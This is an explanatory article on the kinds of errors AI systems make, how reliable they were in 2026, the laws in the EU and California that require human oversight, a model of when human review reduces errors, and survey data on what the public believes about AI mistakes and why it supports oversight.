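# Public understanding of AI error and support for human oversight requirements

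## Kinds of AI error and kinds of human oversight

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make mistakes when they answer questions, write text, sort job applications and score loan requests. In opinion surveys, large majorities of people say they want humans to supervise AI decisions or be able to override them. Some legislatures have passed laws that require this or something close to it. A human oversight requirement is a rule that a person must review an AI system's decision, be able to override it, or be available to decide in the system's place.

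People may support human oversight requirements because they know that AI makes mistakes, but this is hard to test, partly because "error" and "oversight" each cover several different things. An error could be a chatbot inventing a court case or a scoring program turning down the wrong applicants. Oversight could mean a clerk reading every decision before it takes effect or an operator watching a screen with a stop button within reach.

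### Four kinds of error

Much of the public discussion concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their best-known fault is hallucination, in which the system presents a false or invented statement as fact. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, gives the example of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text program, which inserted fabricated content into transcripts of medical conversations. A doctor who reads such a transcript later cannot easily tell the invented sentences from the real ones.

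Inconsistency is a separate fault, in which the same system gives different answers to the same question or to a trivially changed version of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by researchers at Google, shows models a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. People find this easy, but models from several companies get it wrong. The researchers are concerned about models that succeed at such a task on one or many attempts, but not every time. Users who ask only once will not notice the inconsistency.

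Some AI output is nonsensical, meaning that an ordinary adult can see it is absurd without looking anything up. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, an automatic summary of search results, repeated as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. Shao counts this as a hallucination, and the categories overlap, since the claim was both false and absurd. The distinction still matters for public opinion because almost no one can recognise a plausible error in a medical transcript, whereas the bee story is obviously wrong to almost anyone.

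The remaining kind of error, systematic wrong decisions about people, occurs when a system repeatedly treats a whole group wrongly in the same way. It mostly involves scoring and classification tools, not chatbots. In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out childcare benefit applications for fraud checks, and one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers warn of this general type of harm, saying that biased eligibility or risk-scoring tools for permits and licences can shut certain groups out of public services. Such a tool may be consistent, and its error lies in the pattern across thousands of applicants, but each applicant sees only one refusal. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it is also often impossible to find out why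 an AI system reached a particular decision, which makes it difficult to establish that the system put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

### Why language models invent facts and change their answers

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the text so far, then selects one, adds it and repeats. The probabilities come from statistical patterns in the model's training text. This basic procedure doesn't include a step that checks whether the finished sentence is true.

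The likely continuation of a text is usually also the true one if the training text covers the subject thoroughly. When coverage is thin, the model still writes fluently but can produce plausible falsehoods, such as a made-up reference with a believable author, journal and year. Hallucination rates therefore vary a great deal by topic. Shao cites a test in which ChatGPT hallucinated only 0.6% of its academic references when answering questions about science with a broad, established consensus, considerably less than earlier studies had found. Vague or contradictory questions raise the rate.

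Inconsistency comes from the same procedure. Most chatbots choose the next piece of text partly at random from the likely ones, rather than always taking the most probable one. One different word early in an answer changes the context for every word after it, so asking the same question twice can produce different conclusions. Rewording a question also shifts the probabilities, even if the meaning stays the same.

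Developers have added safeguards, chiefly filters and the ability to search the web before answering. These help, but searching can also introduce errors, for example when the system draws on satire. Shao argues that hallucinations are structurally inevitable as long as models rely mainly on next-word prediction. Even if that is true, how rare they can become is an open question. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 was significantly less likely to hallucinate than its earlier models.

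These errors differ from human ones in origin. Researchers trace human misinformation to cognitive bias, wishful or partisan reasoning, or intent to deceive. According to Shao, a language model's false statement has no belief or motive behind it, so it doesn't help to ask what the speaker wants or how they would know, as people ordinarily do when they doubt someone. The output's fluent and authoritative tone may also lead people to trust it, although Shao treats this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

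AI systems also make errors on unexpected tasks. We can safely assume that a person who solves university mathematics problems can count the mugs on a table, but we can't safely assume the same of an AI system that solves them. Systems manage some very hard tasks and fail at some trivial ones, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier".

### Reliability in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google published in November 2026, tests models at the trivial end of that frontier. Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They wrote new questions of the same type and kept only those that were simple to explain, solvable by an ordinary person without special knowledge, and startling for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail each question at least once in four tries. The team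 expanded the questions it kept into a set of 544 text and image questions, in families of four close variants.

The scores depend heavily on how success is counted. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. They scored 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough. When the researchers required success every time, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models did far worse, and for one of them the gap between what it could do and what it did reliably was 80 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

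A system can score high on one try and still disappoint its users often. Suppose that it is right 97 times in 100 and that its errors fall at random. The chance of four right answers in a row is then 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Someone who asks ten questions has roughly a one-in-four chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and someone who asks fifty has a 78% chance. Regular users can therefore all have stories about AI mistakes even if the mistakes are rare.

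However, the exam's percentages are not error rates for everyday use. Its questions were chosen because models failed them, so models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. In the other direction, the exam leaves out long tasks with many steps, where errors can accumulate. The researchers also selected errors that look absurd and are easy to explain, which are the sort that people share online and that the public is most likely to hear about. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes significant progress on these questions over the preceding six months.

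Other tests from 2026 found much larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 puzzle types. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. The test was small, with only three people and five puzzles of each type, and developers have released newer models since, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

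It is less clear whether one system's failure is evidence about another, though a person who sees one chatbot fail and concludes that they all would is sometimes right. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of published experiments on human judgment adapted for machines, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. Both were more confident and less varied in their judgments than people. The six models in the visual test, by contrast, had little overlap in the puzzles they solved, but they solved so few that little overlap was possible.

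### Levels of human control

Survey researchers usually describe oversight as a scale. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, put four levels of control to representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults, once in early 2022 and again in the summer of 2023:

- a human decides, without AI;
- a human decides, with help from AI;
- AI decides, and a human can intervene;
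- AI decides alone.

The middle two have common names. With a "human in the loop", a person makes or approves each decision with an AI's help. With a "human on the loop", the AI decides while a person watches and can step in. Neither end of the scale involves oversight of AI, since one has no AI and the other has no human. A poll respondent who picks the human-only option has rejected the use of AI for that decision, and an analyst who counts that answer as support for human oversight has merged two different opinions.

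### Oversight in law

Legal rules on human oversight take roughly three forms: a duty of human review before a decision, a power to override or stop the system, and a right to have a human decide instead. These forms do not match the survey scale exactly.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, is a clear example of human review before a decision, known in surveys as a "human in the loop." Health insurers in the state may use AI to process requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may determine that a treatment is not medically necessary.

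The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on the power to override. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for scoring exams, sorting CVs and judging creditworthiness. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The article leaves open the empirical question of whether reviewers who are aware of this bias catch more errors.

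For most high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, it bars the organisation using the system from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

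These requirements are not yet binding. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed it, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Under the EU's amending regulation, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit and law enforcement among these uses. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

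An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), contains the right to a human instead. Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are broad. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, an organisation may automate such a decision with the person's express consent, where a contract makes it necessary, or where EU or national law authorises it. In the consent and contract cases, Article 22(3) guarantees people at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The word "solely" narrows the right further, because a company can argue that a human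 took part if an employee glances at each score before sending a refusal.

The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a simplification of EU digital law. In early 2026 a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop these changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only when Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. So the existing Article 22 still applies for now.

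A poll respondent who agrees that "humans should oversee AI" could have any of these arrangements in mind. The Californian rule puts a professional between the machine and the patient. Article 14 applies to the system's maker and gives the affected person no right to invoke directly. Article 22 does give that person a right, but they have to invoke it themselves.

### Awareness, understanding, trust, acceptance and support

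Opinion research on AI error measures at least five different things, and studies often measure one and report another. Awareness of error means knowing that AI systems make mistakes. Understanding means also knowing how often they err, on what tasks and why. A person may have heard about chatbots inventing court cases but not know whether chatbots get one answer in five wrong or one in five hundred. Researchers use "calibration" to mean how closely people's beliefs about a system's reliability match its actual reliability.

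Trust is a readiness to rely on a system, and acceptance is a willingness to use it or to see others use it for a given purpose. Baumann and colleagues stress that the two are distinct, although trust can help predict acceptance. Support for an oversight rule differs from both because it concerns what the law should require of everyone. A radiologist may trust a diagnostic program and still want a law that makes a doctor sign off on its findings. Someone who distrusts AI entirely may see no point in such a law and prefer a ban.

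Human involvement can also change people's acceptance of AI without changing the number of errors. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, compares two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatment, one automatically and one with doctors who review the plans. The article reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to see AI adopted, but only limited evidence that doing so reduces the risks. People expect a human to consider their circumstances, show empathy, be open to persuasion and answer for the outcome. They can expect all of this without knowing how often the AI is wrong. A survey that finds people more comfortable with a supervised system therefore measures acceptance, and does not by itself show whether they had AI errors in mind.

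The definition of AI researchers give respondents raises a similar difficulty. Baumann and colleagues described it as software that learns from data and makes decisions or predictions, with voice assistants and self-driving cars among the examples. People who answered with a self-driving car in mind were probably not thinking about chatbots that invent references or change their answers.

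## The argument that awareness of error leads to support for oversight

The simplest explanation for the popularity of human oversight is that people have seen AI make mistakes and want someone to catch them. The argument has four steps:

1. People notice that AI systems make errors.
2. They infer that AI will also err in decisions that matter, such as diagnoses, loans and benefit claims.
3. They believe that a human reviewer would catch those errors.
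4. They therefore support a rule that requires human oversight.

Scholars often justify oversight with a similar argument. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) defines effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using AI, including inaccurate and unfair outputs. But the public may support a law for reasons other than those that justify it, and the argument that awareness of error leads to support can fail at any of its steps.

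### Where the argument can fail

People notice only the errors they can recognise, so an electrician who asks a chatbot about wiring will spot mistakes that a novice misses. Those who rarely use AI may know of its errors only from the news, so their awareness depends more on press coverage than on how often the systems fail.

The inference to important decisions assumes that one system's failures are evidence of another's. A chatbot that invents references is weak evidence about a program that reads X-rays. Someone whose chatbot has always been right can make the same mistake by trusting a biased benefits tool. The inference also leaves out how often people err. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued that any case for a right to a human decision must rest on some comparison of humans with machines, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). Someone who thinks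 an AI misjudges one loan in ten and loan officers misjudge two in ten is aware of AI error but has no accuracy-based reason to prefer the loan officer.

People who expect reviewers to catch errors may still not want a rule requiring review. They could prefer stricter testing, compensation for victims, leaving the choice to hospitals and banks, or no AI at all. In the Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues, the share who wanted humans and AI to decide together fell from 72% to 67% between 2022 and 2023, while the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Growing worry about AI can therefore reduce the number of people who choose oversight.

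The remaining step, the belief that a human would catch the errors, is true only under certain conditions.

### When human review reduces errors

Suppose that an AI errs at rate *e*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but also wrongly reverses a share *f* of its correct outputs. The errors that remain are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced, so the final error rate is

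*e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*).

Review helps only if this is lower than *e*, which is the case when

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of an AI's errors and wrongly reverses 3% of its correct outputs. If the AI errs 10% of the time, 1,000 decisions contain 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 60 of them but wrongly reverses 27 of the 900 correct decisions, which leaves 67 errors, or 6.7%. If the AI errs only 2% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 12 of 20 errors but wrongly reverses about 29 correct decisions, which raises the error rate to about 3.7%. This reviewer reduces the number of errors only when the AI's error rate is above about 4.8%.

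Wrongful reversals matter a great deal because a good AI produces far more correct outputs than errors. If *f* stayed at 3%, even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than they removed when the AI erred less than 2.9% of the time. Cutting *f* to 0.5% and leaving *c* at 60% would lower the break-even error rate to 0.8%.

Reviewers who are told to be more suspicious will reject more good outputs along with the bad ones, so the instruction doesn't solve the problem. Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones (sensitivity) from their general readiness to reject outputs (response bias). Only better sensitivity can raise *c* without also raising *f*.

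Reviewers may overrule an AI too often for several reasons. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, people responsible for a decision feel a need to contribute to it. They also underestimate how good the systems are and tend to trust human judgment more. They would need what the article calls a "God's eye view" to step in only when the AI is wrong.

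The magazine's other article on oversight describes a hypothetical hospital AI that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and the doctor's opinion always prevails, then *c* is 80%, *f* is 20%, and the final error rate is 20%, the same as the doctors' own. The doctors can improve on the AI only by overruling it just in cases where it is more likely than they are to be wrong.

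The formula treats *c* and *f* as fixed, although In-Mind reports that people find it harder to tell accurate from inaccurate outputs as AI systems become more advanced. If so, *c* may fall as the AI improves, which would raise the break-even point. The formula also counts all errors as equally harmful. Under California's rule for health insurers, a physician who misses an AI's mistaken refusal leaves a patient without necessary treatment, while one who wrongly overturns a refusal costs the insurer money. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, the break-even point in the example falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%.

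Checking also takes time, so there is a separate error rate below which it isn't worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes an experiment in which one AI model checks drafts written by another. The instructions count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours (600 minutes). A full check takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time only when the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. A full check caught every planted error in that task, so this threshold reflects only the reviewer's time. It is close to the 4.8% above by coincidence.

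Hardly anyone who answers a poll will have made such a calculation. The four-step argument can explain public opinion if people merely believe a reviewer would help, but it can justify the policy only if that belief is true.

### Other reasons for wanting a human

People may also want a human involved for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a human can play. The corrective ones are fixing errors, adjusting for unusual situations and countering bias. A human can also serve as a backstop in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the person affected, or take responsibility for the outcome.

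The case for accountability is that somebody should have to answer for a decision that ruins someone's life, however rarely such decisions occur. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) describes why this is difficult with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. It seems unfair to blame commanders for a strike they could neither foresee nor control, and the weapon can't be blamed because it is not a moral agent. Critics reply that programmers can still answer for how they designed the weapon, and commanders for when they used it. A human reviewer may not solve the problem either, and the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns organisations against adding one to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

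Arguments from dignity concern how an institution treats a person, regardless of what it decides. An essay in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, holds that courts and agencies owe people a hearing before someone who can grasp, "on a visceral level", what prison or the loss of benefits means. A sentencing program could not meet this requirement even if it never erred. *Robots and Respect*, an article on autonomous weapons, defends the intuition that there is something wrong with letting machines choose targets, though it accepts that the ethical case for doing so is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings. Sceptics answer that it may make no difference to victims whether a human or a machine kills them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right to a human decision has secured neither accuracy nor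 dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency.

The ability to contest a decision matters most to people whose circumstances the system's designers never anticipated. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* points out that a human can respond to new arguments and information, which a mechanical process cannot. The essay also warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes. Someone could still want an appeal to a person, even if appeals make decisions slightly less accurate on average.

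Job protection is a more practical motive. A law that reserves a decision for physicians also obliges insurers to keep paying physicians to make it. This reason for oversight doesn't depend on AI making errors, and it becomes stronger as AI improves and can replace more workers.

### Delegation and loss of control

Political scientists have long studied delegation. In principal-agent theory, a "principal" gives work to an "agent" whose actions the principal can't fully observe and whose aims may differ from the principal's. Voters delegate to politicians this way, and ministers to civil servants. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, extend the theory to AI, with the public as the ultimate principal.

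Principal-agent theory does not exactly fit government use of AI. The theory usually assumes a self-interested agent who may shirk. An AI system has no such interest, but biased training data or a badly specified objective can still make its outputs depart from what the government wants. The theory also assumes that the principal can dictate the terms, whereas a government that buys AI often depends on an outside vendor.

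Wuttke and colleagues identify three problems with delegating government decisions to AI. Officials may be unable to assess how the AI reaches its decisions, citizens may have no clear way to challenge them, and the government may come to depend on the system, which makes the delegation hard to reverse. An office that automates its casework needs fewer caseworkers, and over time it loses the people who knew how to do the work. If the system later performs badly, or the public changes its mind, nobody is left to take over. The better the AI works at first, the faster this happens, a pattern the researchers call "failure by success". On this view, requiring human involvement keeps it possible to reverse the delegation.

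The researchers tested the theory on about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom, who read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. When the text described AI doing routine work and bringing benefits, respondents trusted the government more than when human officials did the work. Yet they also felt a greater loss of control, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, which shows that unease about control can grow even when people hear only good things about an AI's performance. Adding a paragraph about dependence on AI had a much larger effect. Of those who read it, 82% felt a lack of control, compared with 45% of those who read about human officials. The researchers did not ask about oversight rules, and the added paragraph spelled out the risks, so the experiment can't show how many people worry about dependence unprompted.

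Fear of losing control can also be about rare disasters. An average error rate is a poor guide to the worst that a system could do, and Rosendorf and colleagues note that an algorithm may keep operating incorrectly for a long time because it lacks the awareness to change course. A person might want a stop button on a very reliable AI for the same reason passengers want emergency brakes on a train.

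### Contingent and non-contingent objections

Only some of these objections would disappear if AI became good enough. Writers on autonomous weapons call an objection contingent if it depends on the limits of current technology, such as a drone's inability to tell fighters from civilians. A non-contingent objection, such as the claim that automated killing is inherently immoral, would remain however well the drone performed. Simon Friis and James Riley similarly distinguish "performance-based" from "principle-based" resistance to AI in jobs, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They classify objections to AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists as principle-based.

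Some objections are hard to classify. Rosendorf and colleagues note that concern about responsibility is contingent if people only want someone to be legally liable, but may be non-contingent if they think justice requires a morally responsible decision-maker. Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise a contingent objection when they write that algorithms are not yet ready for the emotional and moral side of decisions about people, and a non-contingent one when they add that algorithms "might never be". A poll respondent who says that computers don't understand people could mean either.

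A non-contingent objection need not be decisive. Someone can believe that machine decisions are always somewhat degrading and still accept them if they save enough lives to outweigh that objection.

### What each account predicts

These accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when people learn that an AI is more accurate than a person.

| Reason for supporting oversight | Expected effect of learning that the AI is more accurate than a person | What should reduce support more |
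|---|---|---|
| AI makes errors | Support falls | Evidence that reviewers add errors |
| Accountability | Little change | Clear liability for developers and users |
| Dignity | Little change | Little, if the objection is non-contingent |
| Ability to contest decisions | Little change | Another effective way to appeal |
| Reversible delegation | Little change, or a rise if people expect more dependence | Trained staff who could take over |
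| Fear of losing control | Little change, or a rise if greater ability seems threatening | Strict limits on what the system can do |
| Job protection | Support rises | Security for the affected workers |

The prediction for errors needs a qualification, because an AI can be more accurate than a person and still benefit from that person's review. If the AI errs 6% of the time and a person working alone errs 10%, the reviewer in the earlier example would still cut the AI's error rate to about 5.2%. Anyone who assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision should want review for any AI that isn't perfect. Researchers therefore can't treat continued support for oversight as evidence against a concern about errors unless they also ask what people expect the reviewer to achieve.

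The wording of the question matters too. Good news about accuracy might persuade some people who wanted no AI to accept it under supervision, and some who wanted supervision to let the AI decide alone. Support for oversight could then stay level while many people changed their minds. Experiments that measure only whether people would accept or prefer an AI cannot rule this out. In the drone study, for example, many more respondents chose the autonomous drone after reading that it was less likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, though some aversion remained. The researchers did not ask them what rules should govern its use.

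## Surveys of what people know about AI errors

The argument that awareness of error leads to support for oversight depends on people noticing that AI systems make mistakes. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they do. The University of Wisconsin-Madison researchers surveyed 2,519 US adults through an online panel between 7 and 16 October 2025, asking how far they agreed with eight statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

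| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong | 74.4% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| AI may give you a wrong answer when you ask it a fact | 65.6% | 25.2% | 9.3% |
| I have seen AI give me a wrong answer that sounded real | 53.3% | 24.7% | 22.0% |
| I have heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up | 46.6% | 23.5% | 29.9% |
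| I know what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating | 39.7% | 22.6% | 37.7% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth | 18.0% | 31.1% | 50.9% |
| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | 14.9% | 36.4% | 48.7% |
| If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up | 8.6% | 23.7% | 67.6% |

Only 5% of respondents disagreed that a definitive answer from an AI might be mistaken. This is an easy statement to accept, since a doctor or an encyclopedia might be mistaken too. The belief may help make oversight popular overall, but it is so widely held that it is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement about whether to require oversight.

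The word "hallucinate" is much less familiar than AI itself. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 96% of US adults said they had heard or read at least a little about AI. Fewer than half of the Wisconsin respondents had heard that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up, and that figure may overstate familiarity with the word, because someone who had heard only that AI makes things up could also agree. More people said they had seen a convincing wrong answer than said they had heard that AI can hallucinate or make things up, so some probably learned about AI errors from using it rather than from the news.

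### When AI goes wrong

People are less sure about when AI makes mistakes. About half of the Wisconsin respondents rejected the claim that a well-written prompt always produces the truth, and about half rejected the claim that AI makes things up only when someone misuses it. Few people believed either claim. The rest, 31% and 36% respectively, chose the middle of the scale, compared with 20% for the statement about definitive answers. The published scale has no "don't know" option, so the middle answers probably include many people who didn't know.

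Both misconceptions are exaggerations of something true, because clear prompts and careful use reduce errors but don't eliminate them. The same is true of internet access, and two-thirds of respondents knew that a system connected to the internet can still invent things.

People's beliefs about what causes AI errors affect what they think would fix the problem. Someone who blames errors on badly written prompts has a reason to want better-trained users, but not necessarily a law requiring a second person to review the output.

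### Errors people have met

The polling company Opinium carried out the fieldwork for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) in Britain in April 2026. Researchers asked 899 university students and 837 workers who use AI whether AI-produced work or content they used had ever had any of six problems, and 85% of the students and 65% of the workers picked at least one.

The 85% figure counts students who reported any problem on the list, which included missing nuance, the wrong tone, bland writing and unhelpful advice, not just factual errors. Among the students, 37% reported factual errors and 31% reported made-up sources, quotes or statistics. Among the workers, the shares were 30% and 18%. Some students will have reported both problems, so the share who had noticed at least one of them is between 37% and 68%.

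These problems caused a minor inconvenience at most, according to 55% of students and 58% of workers. Another 36% of students and 32% of workers called the problems moderate, and 9% of students and 7% of workers called them serious. King's College London also surveyed employers. Of the 460 businesses that used AI, 30% had seen factual errors in its work and 28% had seen none of the six problems.

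Students may report more problems than workers because they use AI more. Some 77% use it at least a few times a month, against 46% of workers. Their work also makes some errors easier to find. An essay needs references, and anyone who looks up an invented one will find that it doesn't exist. A worker who uses AI to summarise a long report has no equally simple way to check whether the summary misstates it.

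For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its model Claude to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes their hopes and worries. The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in any way that would go against what they wanted or valued, and people answered in their own words. Claude then sorted each person's answers into as many categories as applied.

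Unreliability was the most common concern among the users interviewed, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Users raised the subject themselves, so the figure is a better guide to what is on their minds than answers chosen from a list would be. At some point in the interview, 37% of users described AI's unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions. Nearly four in five of them had experienced the problem first-hand, while fewer than half of those who worried that AI would weaken their thinking had seen this happen.

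Anthropic classified worries about AI making decisions without oversight under autonomy, not unreliability. The company did not publish how many people voiced both concerns, so it isn't clear whether users who complain about errors are also the ones who worry about unsupervised decisions. Concern about jobs and the economy was the most closely tied to people's general opinion of AI, ahead of unreliability.

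Anthropic found that people in law, finance, government and healthcare brought up AI in decision-making, whether positively or negatively, at nearly twice the average rate. Nearly half of the lawyers had found AI unreliable themselves, yet lawyers also reported the most benefit from using it to make decisions.

Everyone interviewed had a Claude account, so the findings don't represent the general public. People who had given up on AI because of its mistakes were mostly absent. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which may have encouraged positive answers. The company that makes Claude used its own model to conduct and classify the interviews, although the answers covered AI products in general.

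### How often, and on what

Whether people know that AI makes mistakes, or have seen it make one, is a poor guide to how often they think it does. Pollsters have mostly studied these estimates indirectly, by asking about trust and confidence, and the answers depend heavily on the options offered.

In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 US adult citizens in spring 2026, 47% said they trusted AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide accurate information, and 45% said "not much" or "not at all". In another survey, YouGov asked about trust in AI to make recommendations or provide information, and included a neutral option. In that survey, 31% expressed trust, 41% expressed distrust and 23% were neutral. The neutral option may not explain the whole difference in trust, because the questions were also worded differently.

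AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that the share of US adults with little or no confidence in information from AI has fallen since 2024. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 1,036 US adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. Only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI chatbots or search results is reliable and factual, 41% were somewhat confident, and 49% were not very or not at all confident, down from 64% in 2024. The 15-point fall is too large to be sampling error, and it is in the right direction, since the systems became more accurate over those two years. The fall doesn't show whether people are now too confident or still not confident enough.

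The same poll came closer to asking about frequency when it asked how often the results of AI chat programs are based on factual information. Of the adults polled, 41% said rarely or never, 43% said sometimes, and 16% said often or always. Taken literally, "rarely or never" is far too pessimistic, since even in Google's exam the best models got nearly every question right on a single try.

It may be a mistake to take the answers literally, though, because many people seem to use such a scale to express distrust rather than estimate a frequency. In the same set of questions, 34% of adults said that media reporting is rarely or never based on facts, and 53% said this of the Republican Party's campaign messages. The answer "sometimes" is also imprecise, because it could describe a system that is right one time in twenty or nineteen times in twenty.

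To measure how accurately people estimate AI error, a pollster would have to ask for a number, such as how many answers in a hundred are wrong, and compare it with tests of the same system on the same kind of task. None of these questions allowed that comparison, so the answers can show that people are wary of AI but not whether they are too wary.

People's opinions of AI vary by task. YouGov asked respondents to compare AI with people who do various tasks professionally. For translating languages, 47% thought AI was better and 19% thought it was worse. Opinion was less favourable for diagnosing medical conditions (22% better, 38% worse), choosing job candidates (12% better, 50% worse) and judging court cases (10% better, 57% worse). Between 13% and 25% were not sure, depending on the task.

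This pattern fits the idea that people want oversight because of AI errors, since respondents doubted AI most on some of the decisions for which legislators have written oversight rules. But YouGov asked how "capable" AI is, which covers more than accuracy. A respondent who thinks only a human has the right to send someone to prison may well rate AI as a poor judge. These figures don't separate that non-contingent objection from a belief that AI would get more verdicts wrong.

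Views in the Wisconsin survey were similarly mixed. While 49% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems can produce reliable content, only 26% thought these systems can tell what is true from what is false. Only 22% thought they can make the right decisions without human supervision, and just over half disagreed. These views are compatible, since a person may think that AI output is usually fine and still not want the system to make decisions unsupervised.

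### Checking and editing

Many people don't regularly check what AI produces, though they might be expected to if they know it can be wrong. King's College London asked users how often they verify AI output before using it, for example by looking at original sources. Among students, 43% said "usually" or "always", 37% said "sometimes", and 19% said "rarely" or "never". Among workers, the figures were 44%, 31% and 25%. Users may check less often than they report, because people tend to overstate how often they do things they think they should do.

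According to AP-NORC, only 20% of US adults find it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 42% find it difficult. Yet 35% say it is easy to use AI to get reliable information in their daily lives, so at least 15% of adults think they can easily get reliable information from AI but don't find it easy to verify. They may be right that the information is reliable, but they are judging it by something other than their own checks, such as the product's reputation or the absence of obvious mistakes so far.

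Data on editing support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including 6% with no changes. They heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Ipsos (2026) drew the sample from a panel recruited by random selection, which makes it more representative than a panel people sign up for.

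Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality. Workers may edit lightly because the output was good or because they didn't look closely. The size of an edit also has little to do with the size of the error, since correcting one digit in a dosage is a minor edit and rewriting a correct but dull paragraph is a major one. The percentages are also based on workers' general impressions of how they handle each kind of task, not on a count of individual documents.

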